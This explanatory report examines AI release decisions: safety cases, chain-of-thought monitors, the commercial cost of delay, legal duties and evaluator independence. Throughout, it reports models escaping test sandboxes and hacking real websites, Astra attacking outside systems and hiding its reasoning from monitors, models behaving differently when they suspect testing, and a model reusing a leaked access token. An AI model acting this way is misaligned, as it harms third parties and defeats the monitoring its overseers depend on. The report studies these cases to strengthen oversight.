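
OpenAI reserved Astra's most advanced cyber functions for testers and set other conditions on its release. Ordinary users could get help with defensive work such as reviewing code for security flaws, but not with creating exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI also extended its misalignment monitoring to every customer task in which Astra uses tools, despite the computing power this requires. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, the user may have to review the action before Astra continues. If it interrupts a task run through the programming interface, the task stops.

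The largest remaining doubt was about the monitors, which read the model's chain of thought (the text in which it reasons before acting). Astra had become better at controlling that text, less likely to write anything incriminating in it, and able to do more without written reasoning. OpenAI still released Astra, arguing that its tests showed the model was more likely than Sol to respect restrictions, and that good behaviour matters more than monitoring in a large public release.

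That argument is weaker if Astra reveals less in its chain of thought, because OpenAI judged the chain of thought to identify misbehaviour in the replay of employees' coding tasks. Some of the drop from 73 flags to 34 could then come from poorer detection rather than better behaviour. This problem is probably small for destructive acts such as deleting files, since OpenAI found that monitors can usually recognise them from the actions alone. It is more serious for subtle sabotage, where a deliberate failure looks like an honest mistake. An assessment of Astra should therefore give separate levels of confidence for destructive acts and subtle sabotage.

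OpenAI has since made monitoring central to its proposals for the whole industry. According to InfoCom, it suggested in December 2026 that companies show they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit. The test for the first limit would focus on whether developers can still monitor the model.

### A safety case for each stage

In OpenAI's three-stage account, published on 18 November 2026, safety reviews must address a different question at each stage because the protections that matter change. The company now wants each frontier training run to have a safety case, or something close to one. Its early guidelines for these cases cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents.

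At the research stage, the safety case has to show that the model cannot get out of its sandbox and that staff can stop it quickly if it starts to. OpenAI keeps its training environments off the live internet. If monitors detect that a model has reached it, the work stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A system called Control Room connects the safety case to the software that runs the model. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have a link to an approved safety case. The job gets an identification number, and the software checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. After a stop order, the model can produce output for at most another 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, it denies all requests.

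OpenAI has two pieces of evidence that its monitors would notice an escape. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack through the new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. But the designers already knew about that attack, so the replay is weak evidence that the monitors would catch an unfamiliar one. The other piece of evidence is an actual breach on 20 September, when a model in training reached the internet through a mistake in the network settings. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

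That breach is good evidence that the monitors work and that the sandbox can fail. A safety case that relied on both would have to be revised. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, as the Chinese technology site IT Home reported.

**Internal deployment.** Once employees start using a model, they can connect it to the internet, the company's messages, its code and its internal systems. The developer can then no longer rely on containment to argue that the model is safe, so it has to show that the model behaves well and that monitors would catch any misbehavior. For Astra, OpenAI introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before internal use, followed by a period of limited access before more employees could use it for coding.

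The limited period is also a test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a few employees tried a model built for long tasks and saw kinds of failure that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests.

**External deployment.** After release, the users include strangers who may try to cause harm. The case must now show that hostile users cannot extract the dangerous skills and that the monitors work on customers' tasks. Internal evidence helps only partly. OpenAI warns that its replay of employees' coding is a better guide to internal than to external risk, since customers use the model differently.

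The steps of such a case also depend on one another. Apollo Research, one of the four outside assessors that OpenAI engaged in November, is examining an argument that models are not secretly working against the company. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists the argument's four claims: training did not reward such behaviour, strong tests do not bring it out, models have not attempted it in internal use, and monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The third claim depends on the fourth, because finding no attempts proves little if the monitors cannot see them. Astra's more guarded reasoning puts the fourth claim in doubt.

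### What a usable assessment contains

An assessment is usable if someone who did not run the tests can tell what it concludes, how far to trust it and when to reopen it. The table outlines an assessment of the claim that Astra will keep to its assigned tasks. The evidence is real, but the claim's wording and the confidence level are illustrative and do not come from OpenAI.

| Part | Example for Astra |
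|---|---|
| Claim | With the launch safeguards on, the released version will not attack systems outside its task |
| Evidence | No attacks on OpenAI's planted targets; attacks in 60 of AISI's 499 simulated runs, and in 2 of 500 with explicit limits |
| Confidence | Moderate if the instructions set explicit limits, low if they do not |
| Untested conditions | Real networks; AISI's scenario with OpenAI's monitors running |
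| Dissent | Apollo considers its own low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence either way |
| What would change the conclusion | An attack on an outside system in real use, or proof that Astra attacks targets it believes are real |

The claim should name one version of the model and one form of release. "Astra is safe" is too vague to test. The claim in the table is specific enough to disprove, and it would need rewriting if OpenAI removed the monitors.

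It is easy to be overconfident when a test finds no failures. If a failure never occurs in *n* independent runs, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Apollo ran 20,000 trials in which it explained to Astra the harm that false data labels would do, and Astra produced no false labels. By this rule, the rate in those conditions is probably below about 1 in 6,700. But the calculation holds only for situations like the test, and Astra often suspected that it was being tested. Apollo found signs of this suspicion in 41% of samples at one setting of reasoning effort and in 51% at the highest. If Astra behaves better when it thinks someone is testing it, more trials of the same kind would not settle how it behaves with customers.

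Assessments should record dissent because a recommendation tends to hide it. If one security engineer in ten thinks the sandbox will fail, the chief executive needs to know why, because the other nine may have overlooked something. The terms Apollo agreed with OpenAI offer a model for in-house reports. Apollo will state which questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any removals affect its conclusions.

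The last row of the table describes an event for staff to watch for after launch. It works best if it also specifies a response. For example, under OpenAI's rule for its most urgent alerts, staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. An engineer on night duty can apply that rule without reconsidering how much risk is acceptable.

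### Common faults and their signs

Assessors often test an earlier checkpoint, a version of the model saved before training ended. They may have no choice if the launch is close. Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra that it considered representative. But later training can change what a test measures. Astra's ability to control its chain of thought grew during reinforcement learning, so a test halfway through would have made the model seem easier to monitor than it turned out to be. Readers should check which version was tested and when. If the released version came later, the developer should repeat at least the most important tests on it.

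Apollo had three days to test Astra and could see its chain of thought at high volume on only two of them. Apollo said the short time and Astra's awareness of being tested were reasons not to read much into the model's low rates of misbehaviour. Testers who were rushed often sound less certain about their results than the people who quote those results.

Weak elicitation is hard to spot because a badly run test and a harmless model both produce low scores. Examining the failed attempts helps tell them apart. If the model refused, lacked a tool it needed, had only one attempt, or was still improving when the testers stopped, the score reflects the test conditions. An assessment that reports low capability should describe how the testers tried to get a high score, including any check for sandbagging.

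Caveats also get lost when test reports are summarised. The overview at the front of Astra's system card makes seven main points about safety. One is that Astra is better than Sol at respecting boundaries and staying within its authorised scope, but none includes AISI's finding that Astra attacked outside targets in 12% of runs, which appears much further down the card. On 9 September, six days after the launch, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of limits to say that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that Astra is reliable in other settings. Anyone who had approved the release from an earlier summary would have needed that warning before the launch. The simplest check is to find the test behind each reassuring sentence in a summary and see whether the testers would endorse the sentence as written.

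## Preparing the commercial and legal assessments

A commercial assessment compares the value of releasing the model on the planned date with the value of releasing it later, to fewer people, or with some functions withheld. The difference is the cost of caution, and it can be much smaller than the sales figures suggest.

Anthropic is the best-documented case because of its share sale. The company filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and amended it a week later to add third-quarter results. Revenue for the quarter was $16.956 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), slightly more than the press had reported but still about $1.3 billion a week.

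### The cost of a four-week delay

The crudest estimate of what a four-week delay would cost is four weeks of revenue, or $5.2 billion, but customers would keep paying for existing models in the meantime.

A better estimate starts from revenue growth. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% from the second quarter to the third, or about 3% a week. If all further growth at that rate depended on the new model, a four-week delay would leave revenue about 11% below plan, a loss of some $145 million a week, or $1.9 billion over a quarter. Even this is probably too high, because a company also finds new customers for its existing models.

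Models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue last quarter, according to a prospectus figure reported in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. This figure measures how quickly customers upgrade. It doesn't show that a developer would lose most of its income within half a year if it stopped launching models. If all customers moved to each new model on launch day and spent the same as before, the share would be 100% even though the launch earned nothing extra. To find the gain, finance staff need to compare customers' spending before and after earlier launches.

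Anthropic tells investors that new models drive usage and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*). But the effect varies by model. The commentator thezvi thinks Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter partly because people disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5. A forecast for the next model should therefore allow for a disappointing launch.

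The value of a lead over rivals depends on how long it would last. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that freely downloadable models trail closed ones by about four months. If a rival will catch up four months from now whatever the company does, a one-month delay removes a quarter of the time in which the company can charge more for a better model. The loss would be smaller if the closest rival were delaying too. Prices are also falling. OpenAI cut its prices fivefold in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of Opus by 20% in September.

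Averages can mislead when a few customers account for much of the revenue. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*, report that five customers provided about 25% of revenue, or roughly $8 billion, in the first nine months of 2026. Many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and could leave at any time. Sales staff can ask the largest customers what they would do if the model came a month late, and the answers may be more useful than a growth curve.

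### Revenue, profit and computing bills

Delaying a release costs the company less than the revenue it postpones, because serving customers is expensive. In 2025, Anthropic made 47% of its sales through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, and Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) puts the platforms' fees at about 16 cents per dollar of those sales. The company also has to pay for the computing.

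A successful launch can lose money at first. In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue grew by almost half, but it went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic, as quoted by Rijo, attributed this mainly to $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice, at a much higher price than under long contracts, and also to $2.0 billion of charges for a donation programme. If a launch needs more computing than a company has under long contracts, waiting for cheaper capacity may save money.

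Long contracts can lead a developer to overstate the cost of delaying a release. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity it has ordered is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Anthropic owes this money whether or not it launches a model, so the bill counts towards the cost of a delay only if the delay leaves chips idle. A developer can usually use those chips for existing customers, research or safety tests.

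Whether Anthropic can afford to wait is a separate question, and the answer depends on the length of the delay. Muppidi and Hirsch put its cash and easily sold investments at roughly $132 billion in mid-2026, so a loss of $1.9 billion would take about 1.4% of them. A long delay would be more dangerous. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of spending, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, and NDTV Profit reports that the company has warned that slower growth could raise the risk of defaulting on its financing. An assessment that doesn't distinguish a month's wait from a long delay would exaggerate the threat that the shorter wait poses to the company's survival.

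Developers also face delays unrelated to safety. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic warns investors a training run can last months and still fail. The company has also accepted at least one delay for security, while training a powerful new model, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026). The finance team could check its forecasts against what happened to sales after such episodes.

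### The price of safeguards

OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of roughly 20%, a figure rarely published for a safeguard. Classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word), and OpenAI wants them to raise an alert within 30 minutes of anything worrying. Constantin reports that OpenAI requires the monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and has applied it since 7 August 2026 whenever Astra uses tools.

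A monitoring overhead that adds 20% to a workload takes up a sixth of the new total, not a fifth of the machine as Constantin says. A company with a fixed number of chips would get about 17% less work out of those it monitors. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, so a 20% overhead on all of it would have cost about $1.8 billion. The cost would be lower for a developer that monitors only its most capable models.

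OpenAI would have to monitor Astra's training even if it never launched the model, so finance staff should count only the cost of monitoring customers' tasks in the release decision.

Safeguards also cost money when they interrupt customers, because interruptions make a product harder to sell. At its September launch, Anthropic told some users to expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, as Axios reported, in addition to the large reduction for medical and biology questions. That percentage doesn't show whether the classifier had become better at recognising harmless requests or just more lenient. The commercial and misuse teams therefore both need to know the share of legitimate requests it stops and the share of dangerous ones it lets through.

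Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less careful rivals. A prospectus has to list risks, so the warning is weak evidence that the measures have slowed the company, and it doesn't show by how much. Wang and Soni report that the company did not disclose its spending on safety research and described the returns as unclear. They also report that safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's research computing in a sample week in July. At that level, the direct expense is modest, and most of the commercial cost of caution would come from delay.

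### Trust, and benefits to other people

Releasing a model that causes harm can cost a developer more than delaying the release. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* reports Anthropic's warning that a serious incident involving any company's model could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation for the whole industry. This shared risk gives each developer too little reason to be careful, because a company that delays bears the cost alone while its rivals share the benefit of avoiding an accident. That may help explain why Anthropic, on thezvi's reading of the prospectus, intends to slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

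The company's accounts also omit most of what users gain. If a model speeds up medical research, delaying it harms patients whom a revenue forecast doesn't count. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of losing his father to a disease that later became curable, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Defenders gain most from a model that finds software flaws if they get it before attackers have anything similar. With freely available models four months behind closed ones, giving defenders a model a month late could use up a quarter of their head start.

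Benefits of this kind deserve a separate entry in the assessment, along with the form of release that would deliver them. The defenders' head start supports giving the model to defenders early and may weigh against giving it to everyone. If finance staff include it in "the value of launch", it will appear to support the most profitable option.

### The questions lawyers must answer before a launch

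A legal assessment is most useful when it separates prohibitions from costs. A prohibition means the company may not release the model in this form, in this place, on this date. If the risk is only a cost, the company may release the model but could later have to pay damages, a settlement or lawyers' fees. "Significant legal risk" could mean either, and a chief executive should respond to them differently.

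**The European Union.** The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm to health, safety, security or rights. Developers can show compliance by following the code of practice, whose safety chapter sets out a procedure for assessing and reducing these risks. METR's draft framework is a useful guide to that procedure because it marks which parts come from the code, which from Californian law and which from neither. METR warns that following the draft may not be enough for full compliance.

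In METR's version, the developer defines tiers of risk, including at least one beyond what its models can do now, and states the safeguards each tier requires. It then judges whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, with a margin for uncertainty. It may develop, sell or use the model only if it judges them all acceptable. Before launch it must also complete a model report and assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and checking the risks. The lawyer must confirm that the company made this judgement using criteria it had already written down, and that the people named as responsible had the staff and authority to do the work.

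The developer writes much of this prohibition, so if it defines "acceptable" loosely, the prohibition will stop few launches unless a regulator objects.

Lawyers also need to start early, because in launch week they can't make up for a test the company should have run months before. The EU treats the main training run as the start of a model's life. Under METR's draft, a company would run lighter tests each time effective compute doubles and before new teams get access, then a full assessment before launch. For the most capable models on the market, it would repeat the full assessment at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a more capable replacement is due within a month.

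California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, by the time they launch a new frontier model, a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risk. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about that risk, and lets the state seek penalties from a developer that doesn't follow its own framework. The act contains no general ban on releasing a dangerous model.

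The last provision can turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty. OpenAI's rule was that it must specify safeguards for a Critical model before developing one. A lawyer reviewing Astra would have had to ask whether the state could enforce that rule and whether the August pause satisfied it. Companies may respond by promising less. A lawyer who suggests vaguer wording should have to show the change to the safety staff who rely on the promise.

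**New York and Illinois.** New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original bill would have barred developers from deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments negotiated with Governor Kathy Hochul brought the law much closer to California's disclosure rules, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. Illinois's SB 315 adds an audit requirement from 2028. A developer launching a model before 2028 should already keep records that an auditor could follow without help from the people who wrote them.

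| Law | Main duty at launch | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Judge systemic risks acceptable; prepare a model report | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it; publish a report on the model | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a framework; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

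### Is a fine merely a price?

One could argue that a company should launch and pay fines of this size. A $1 million fine equals less than eight minutes of sales at Anthropic's third-quarter rate. A fine of 3% of its 2025 revenue of nearly $4.6 billion would be about $138 million, or about 18 hours of sales, though a fine based on 2026 revenue could reach $1 billion or more. The legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel defended a version of this argument in 1982, saying that managers should break economic regulations when it is profitable, because a well-chosen penalty already reflects the harm.

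California's numbers don't fit that defence. SB 53 counts more than $1 billion of damage as a catastrophe but sets the maximum penalty at $1 million, so the penalty cannot be the legislature's estimate of the harm. Paying a penalty also doesn't give a company permission to continue. The European Commission can require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and a court can order a company to change its practices, as California is asking in its suit against OpenAI.

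OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, where courts hold that directors breach their duty of loyalty if they knowingly have the company break the law, even for a profit. In a 2011 case about the mining company Massey Energy, the court wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers." A company's charter cannot shield directors from personal liability for a knowing violation. A memo recommending a launch because the fine would cost less than the delay could therefore become evidence against whoever approved it.

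Some evidence also suggests that treating a penalty as a price changes how people behave. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied Israeli day-care centres that began fining parents for collecting their children late. More parents came late, and the number stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Staff who see their employer budget for violations could similarly come to think that violations are acceptable if the company pays for them, though a small day-care fine is very different from a penalty for a company launching an AI model.

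A company can treat a possible fine as a cost when the law is unclear. Suppose its lawyers believe in good faith that a release is lawful, but see a 10% chance that a regulator will disagree and impose a $100 million fine. The expected fine is $10 million, which should be listed among the costs of release along with the lawyers' reasoning. If the lawyers are confident that the release would break the law, the size of the fine should not affect the decision. The company can wait, change the release or exclude the places where it is prohibited. For example, a missing European model report might delay the launch in Europe while customers elsewhere get the model on time.

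### Lawsuits over rushed testing

Most of the legal cost of a release comes from people who say the model harmed them. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Adam, who was 16, had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing of its GPT-4o model into one week to launch before a Google product. OpenAI denies that it caused his death.

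The parents suing in *Raine v. OpenAI* argue that the product's design was defective and that OpenAI was negligent, which makes the release decision part of the case. A jury deciding the negligence claim would ask whether a reasonably careful company would have tested longer. On the design claim, California courts can weigh a design's risks against its benefits and consider whether a safer design was feasible. If the company considered and rejected a stricter classifier or a slower launch, the plaintiffs could cite that option as the safer choice.

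The commercial assessment can become evidence in a lawsuit. Plaintiffs could use a memo that estimates the value of releasing a model a day before Google to show the jury a motive. Writing less would also remove the proof that the company took care, so it is better to record which tests were complete, who asked for more time and why the decision-maker granted or refused it.

*Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports a broader lawsuit, in which a coalition of advocacy groups alleges that Anthropic and other developers knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. Such plaintiffs have difficulty showing an injury that has already happened. In Europe, people who can show one should find it easier to sue, because a new product liability directive treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive also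 lets a court presume that a product was defective if the maker withholds relevant evidence.

Lawyers can seldom give precise probabilities for legal risks, but they can describe the likely claimant, the kind of harm and the evidence a court would see. They can also give a range for the cost and say which change to the release would reduce it most.

### Investors and directors

A publicly traded company must keep its statements to shareholders consistent with what its specialists know. Rijo reports that Anthropic wrote in its amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its own policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Capability findings can therefore matter to investors. When a misuse team at a listed company concludes that a model has crossed a threshold, the lawyers have to decide whether to disclose it and which employees must stop trading shares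 in the meantime.

They also have to compare the release with the chief executive's public statements. On listing day, Amodei said that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to have confidence that its systems are safe. US securities law lets investors sue a company that knowingly or recklessly made a false statement that mattered to the share price. Courts often excuse vague optimism but are less likely to excuse a specific promise. If Anthropic launched a model while its testers were asking for more time, investors who later lost money would probably cite Amodei's statement.

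Prospectuses also change. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) explains that staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, may ask a company to support its claims or say more about the risks, and that companies often revise their filings in response. A release file should therefore name the version the lawyers checked. It also matters whether a warning is up to date, because US courts have allowed claims against companies that described a danger as something that "could" happen when it already had. If testers have seen a safeguard fail, a warning that safeguards might fail may no longer be enough.

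Anthropic's directors have a duty to balance profit against other interests, which protects a director who votes for a costly delay. The duty is much less useful to a member of the public who wants to stop a launch, because only shareholders can sue to enforce it. In a listed company, they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's opening share price of $111.50, $2 million bought about 18,000 shares. Even if shareholders can sue, a court will normally accept a decision by informed directors with no personal stake, unless no sensible person could have approved it.

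The hardest requirement to meet is that directors be informed. In 2019, Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a shareholder to sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak, because the board had no system for keeping itself informed about food safety. Model safety is probably as central to an AI developer as food safety is to an ice-cream maker. Anthropic has warned investors that it may fail to identify a capability it should restrict, and its directors would be in a weak legal position if nobody had told them how the company makes judgement calls about releases.

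### Confidential advice and missing facts

Legal advice is harder to share than the other three assessments. In the United States, a company can usually refuse to show a court the messages in which its employees seek legal advice and its lawyers give it. This protection, called attorney-client privilege, lets people describe a problem frankly. The company can lose the privilege by sharing the advice too widely, so lawyers have good reason to keep their memos away from outside assessors and most colleagues.

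A safety concern can get lost when it is handled as a legal question. Suppose an engineer discovers that a classifier was switched off during part of a test and tells a company lawyer, because the test results appear in a document the state will read. The lawyer concludes in a careful memo that the document needs a small correction. The legal assessment is then recorded in the release file as "no legal obstacle". The misuse team, which relied on the test, never learns that it was faulty, and the chief executive sees two favourable assessments.

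Staff can also use legal privilege to hide messages. In its antitrust case against Google, the US Justice Department accused the company in 2022 of teaching employees to copy lawyers into ordinary business messages so that it could withhold them from courts. Google replied that it taught its staff about privilege as other companies do. If employees at AI developers did the same, they would be most likely to hide worrying messages from their colleagues.

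Privilege protects the conversation with the lawyer but not the underlying facts, a distinction the Supreme Court drew in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* in 1981. So the engineer can still report the switched-off classifier to the misuse team in a plain technical note, while the lawyer's view of what it means for the company stays confidential. A developer could require lawyers to check, before closing any question about a release, whether the facts they have heard appear in another team's assessment. The lawyer would then sign a short statement for the shared file listing any prohibitions, outstanding duties and a rough range of costs. The decision-maker would read the full advice separately.

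That still depends on the lawyer passing the facts on. SB 53 gives employees of large developers another route, an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic danger. The company must update the person who made the report every month on its response, and must share reports and responses with officers and directors at least every quarter. A quarterly review could come too late for a launch that is days away, so a company that wants the channel to inform its release decisions would have to check it before each decision.

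## Checking whether the assessments are independent

Before combining the assessments, the decision-maker needs to know how many separate pieces of evidence they contain. Suppose the security team, the misuse team and an outside laboratory all report that a model stays inside its sandbox. Their reports count as three findings if each ran its own test, but as only one if they all read the same log, and an error in that log would affect all three reports.

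Two assessments are independent in the statistical sense if learning that one is wrong gives no reason to doubt the other. Developers often use the word more narrowly. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defines an independent evaluator as one that holds no equity in the developer and does not depend on it financially or operationally. Meeting this definition removes one motive for a lenient report, but an honest evaluator can still use a faulty test.

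### Four kinds of independence

An evaluator can be independent in pay and employer, in information, in tools and method, and in training.

An evaluator who depends on the developer's fees has a reason to be lenient. METR runs on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, although developers give it free access to their models. Even an unpaid evaluator needs the developer's permission for the next test. Anthropic's evaluators also include Accenture, a consultancy that partnered with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring Claude models to business clients. Favourable findings from a business partner deserve some caution, but criticism from one is more convincing than usual because it goes against the partner's interest.

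Independent information is harder to get because the developer holds nearly all the facts. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied the model and updated answers to METR's questionnaire about key safety claims. If one of those answers had left out an incident, everyone who relied on it would have made the same mistake. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post before it appeared.

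Some information has to stay hidden from the developer too, because a company that has seen the test questions can train on them, even by accident. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a confidential biosecurity benchmark that used secure computation, a way of calculating a result without either side revealing its data. The computation took just over a minute, so this secrecy need not delay a release.

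Tools and methods include the test environment, the grading rules and the harness, which is the software that connects a model to its tools and runs the task. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up the harness for Codex. Such a guide protects against weak elicitation, but a mistake in it would affect every assessor who followed it. AISI tested Astra with a different method and found attacks on outside systems that OpenAI's tests with planted targets had not revealed.

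People with similar training tend to look for the same dangers. Miles Brundage, who leads the auditing organisation AVERI, previously led OpenAI's policy research and AGI readiness teams. He knows from that work where to look inside a developer, but he may also have kept some of his former colleagues' assumptions. Two AI reviewers can have far more in common than two people do, because they may have been trained on much of the same text or even run on the same weights.

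An evaluator who lacks one kind of independence may still have another. OpenAI's staff are not independent of their employer, but if they build their own test environment, their results can expose a flaw in METR's environment.

### What a second opinion is worth

Suppose two evaluators each miss a danger with probability *q*, and their errors have correlation *r*. A correlation of 0 means that their mistakes are unrelated, and 1 means that they always miss the same things. The probability that both miss the danger is

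*q*² + *r* · *q*(1 − *q*)

The first part is the rate at which both evaluators would miss a danger if their mistakes were independent, and the second is the effect of shared mistakes. If each evaluator misses 10% of dangers, 1% get past both when *r* = 0, 5.5% when *r* = 0.5, and 10% when *r* = 1. At *r* = 1, the second evaluator catches nothing the first missed. At *r* = 0.5, each evaluator misses 55% of the dangers the other missed.

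Correlation also affects whom to hire. If the evaluators miss dangers at different rates, *q*₁ and *q*₂, the probability that both miss becomes

*q*₁*q*₂ + *r* · √(*q*₁(1 − *q*₁) · *q*₂(1 − *q*₂))

Suppose a developer's own team misses 10% of dangers, and the developer can add one of two outside laboratories. The first also misses 10% but uses the same tools as the team, so its misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the team's. The second misses 20% but uses its own tools, and its misses have a correlation of 0 with the team's. With the first laboratory, 5.5% of dangers would go undetected, compared with 2% with the second. Real evaluators never reach a correlation of exactly 0, because some dangers are hard for everyone to see, but the second laboratory remains the better choice until its correlation with the team reaches about 0.29.

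Adding more evaluators can't make up for a flaw that affects all of them. Suppose they all use the same test environment, which has a 4% chance of a fault that hides the danger from every evaluator. When the environment works, each evaluator independently misses the danger 6.25% of the time, so each has an overall miss rate of 10%. The chance that all *n* evaluators miss it is 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.0625ⁿ.

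| Number of evaluators | All miss, if fully independent | All miss, with the shared environment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 4.02% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 4.0001% |

The joint miss rate never falls below 4% if all the evaluators use the shared environment, however many the developer adds. If two already use it, adding a third of the same quality would lower the joint miss rate from 4.4% to 4.02%. Adding a weaker evaluator instead, with a 20% miss rate but a separate environment, would lower it to about 0.9%. Inspecting the shared environment would also help, because halving the chance of a fault would halve the 4% minimum.

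These figures are illustrative because developers don't publish the correlations between their evaluators. A decision-maker without an estimate should at least avoid multiplying the miss rates, because that assumes a correlation of zero.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Working separately does not guarantee independent errors, as John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Some engineers hoped to make critical software more reliable by having several teams write the same program and letting the programs vote on each answer. Calculations of the benefit usually assumed that the programs failed independently.

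Knight and Leveson had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a reference program.

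Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave the right answer more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when their individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 such cases if the failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed. Students at different universities had made equivalent mistakes, often because some of the geometry was difficult.

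The experiment covered one small program written by students, so the tenfold excess can't be used to estimate the size of the effect among AI evaluators. But the cause also applies to them, since people who never speak to each other can still fail on the same part of a problem if that part is the hardest. Subtle sabotage by a frontier model is a likely example, because every reviewer has trouble telling it from an honest mistake.

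### One contractor, several developers

Irregular is a security company that tests AI models for several developers. On 4 August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that a mistake in one of Irregular's test environments had given models access to the public internet. The models were supposed to attack a simulated target and had been told they were offline. The fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website, and a model broke into the real one. OpenAI also said that Irregular had reported related incidents involving other developers' models in the same environment, but it did not name those developers.

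A similar mistake affected Meta. The company said the next day that a misconfiguration during testing by Irregular had let its Muse model reach the internet, where the model hacked another company, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

Google and Anthropic had similar incidents. Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May. Anthropic reported in July that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. Irregular's role is documented for OpenAI and Meta, but KTVU names no contractor for Google or Anthropic, so its role there would need to be confirmed before treating all four incidents as one failure.

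If OpenAI and Meta had compared their results before anyone found the mistake, each could have found the other's reassuring. But their tests could share a fault even though the companies had different staff and different models. The internet connection became noticeable once models started attacking real systems, but a fault that only lowered a model's scores might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

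Test runs can also affect one another directly. In a separate evaluation, AISI deliberately allowed internet access, and GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public.

Irregular is writing a white paper on running such tests safely, and OpenAI plans to take part. If other evaluators adopt the paper's advice, they will avoid the mistakes it covers, but any mistake missing from it will be common to all of them. A release file should therefore list who built each test environment, who else uses it and who last inspected it.

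### AI systems as reviewers

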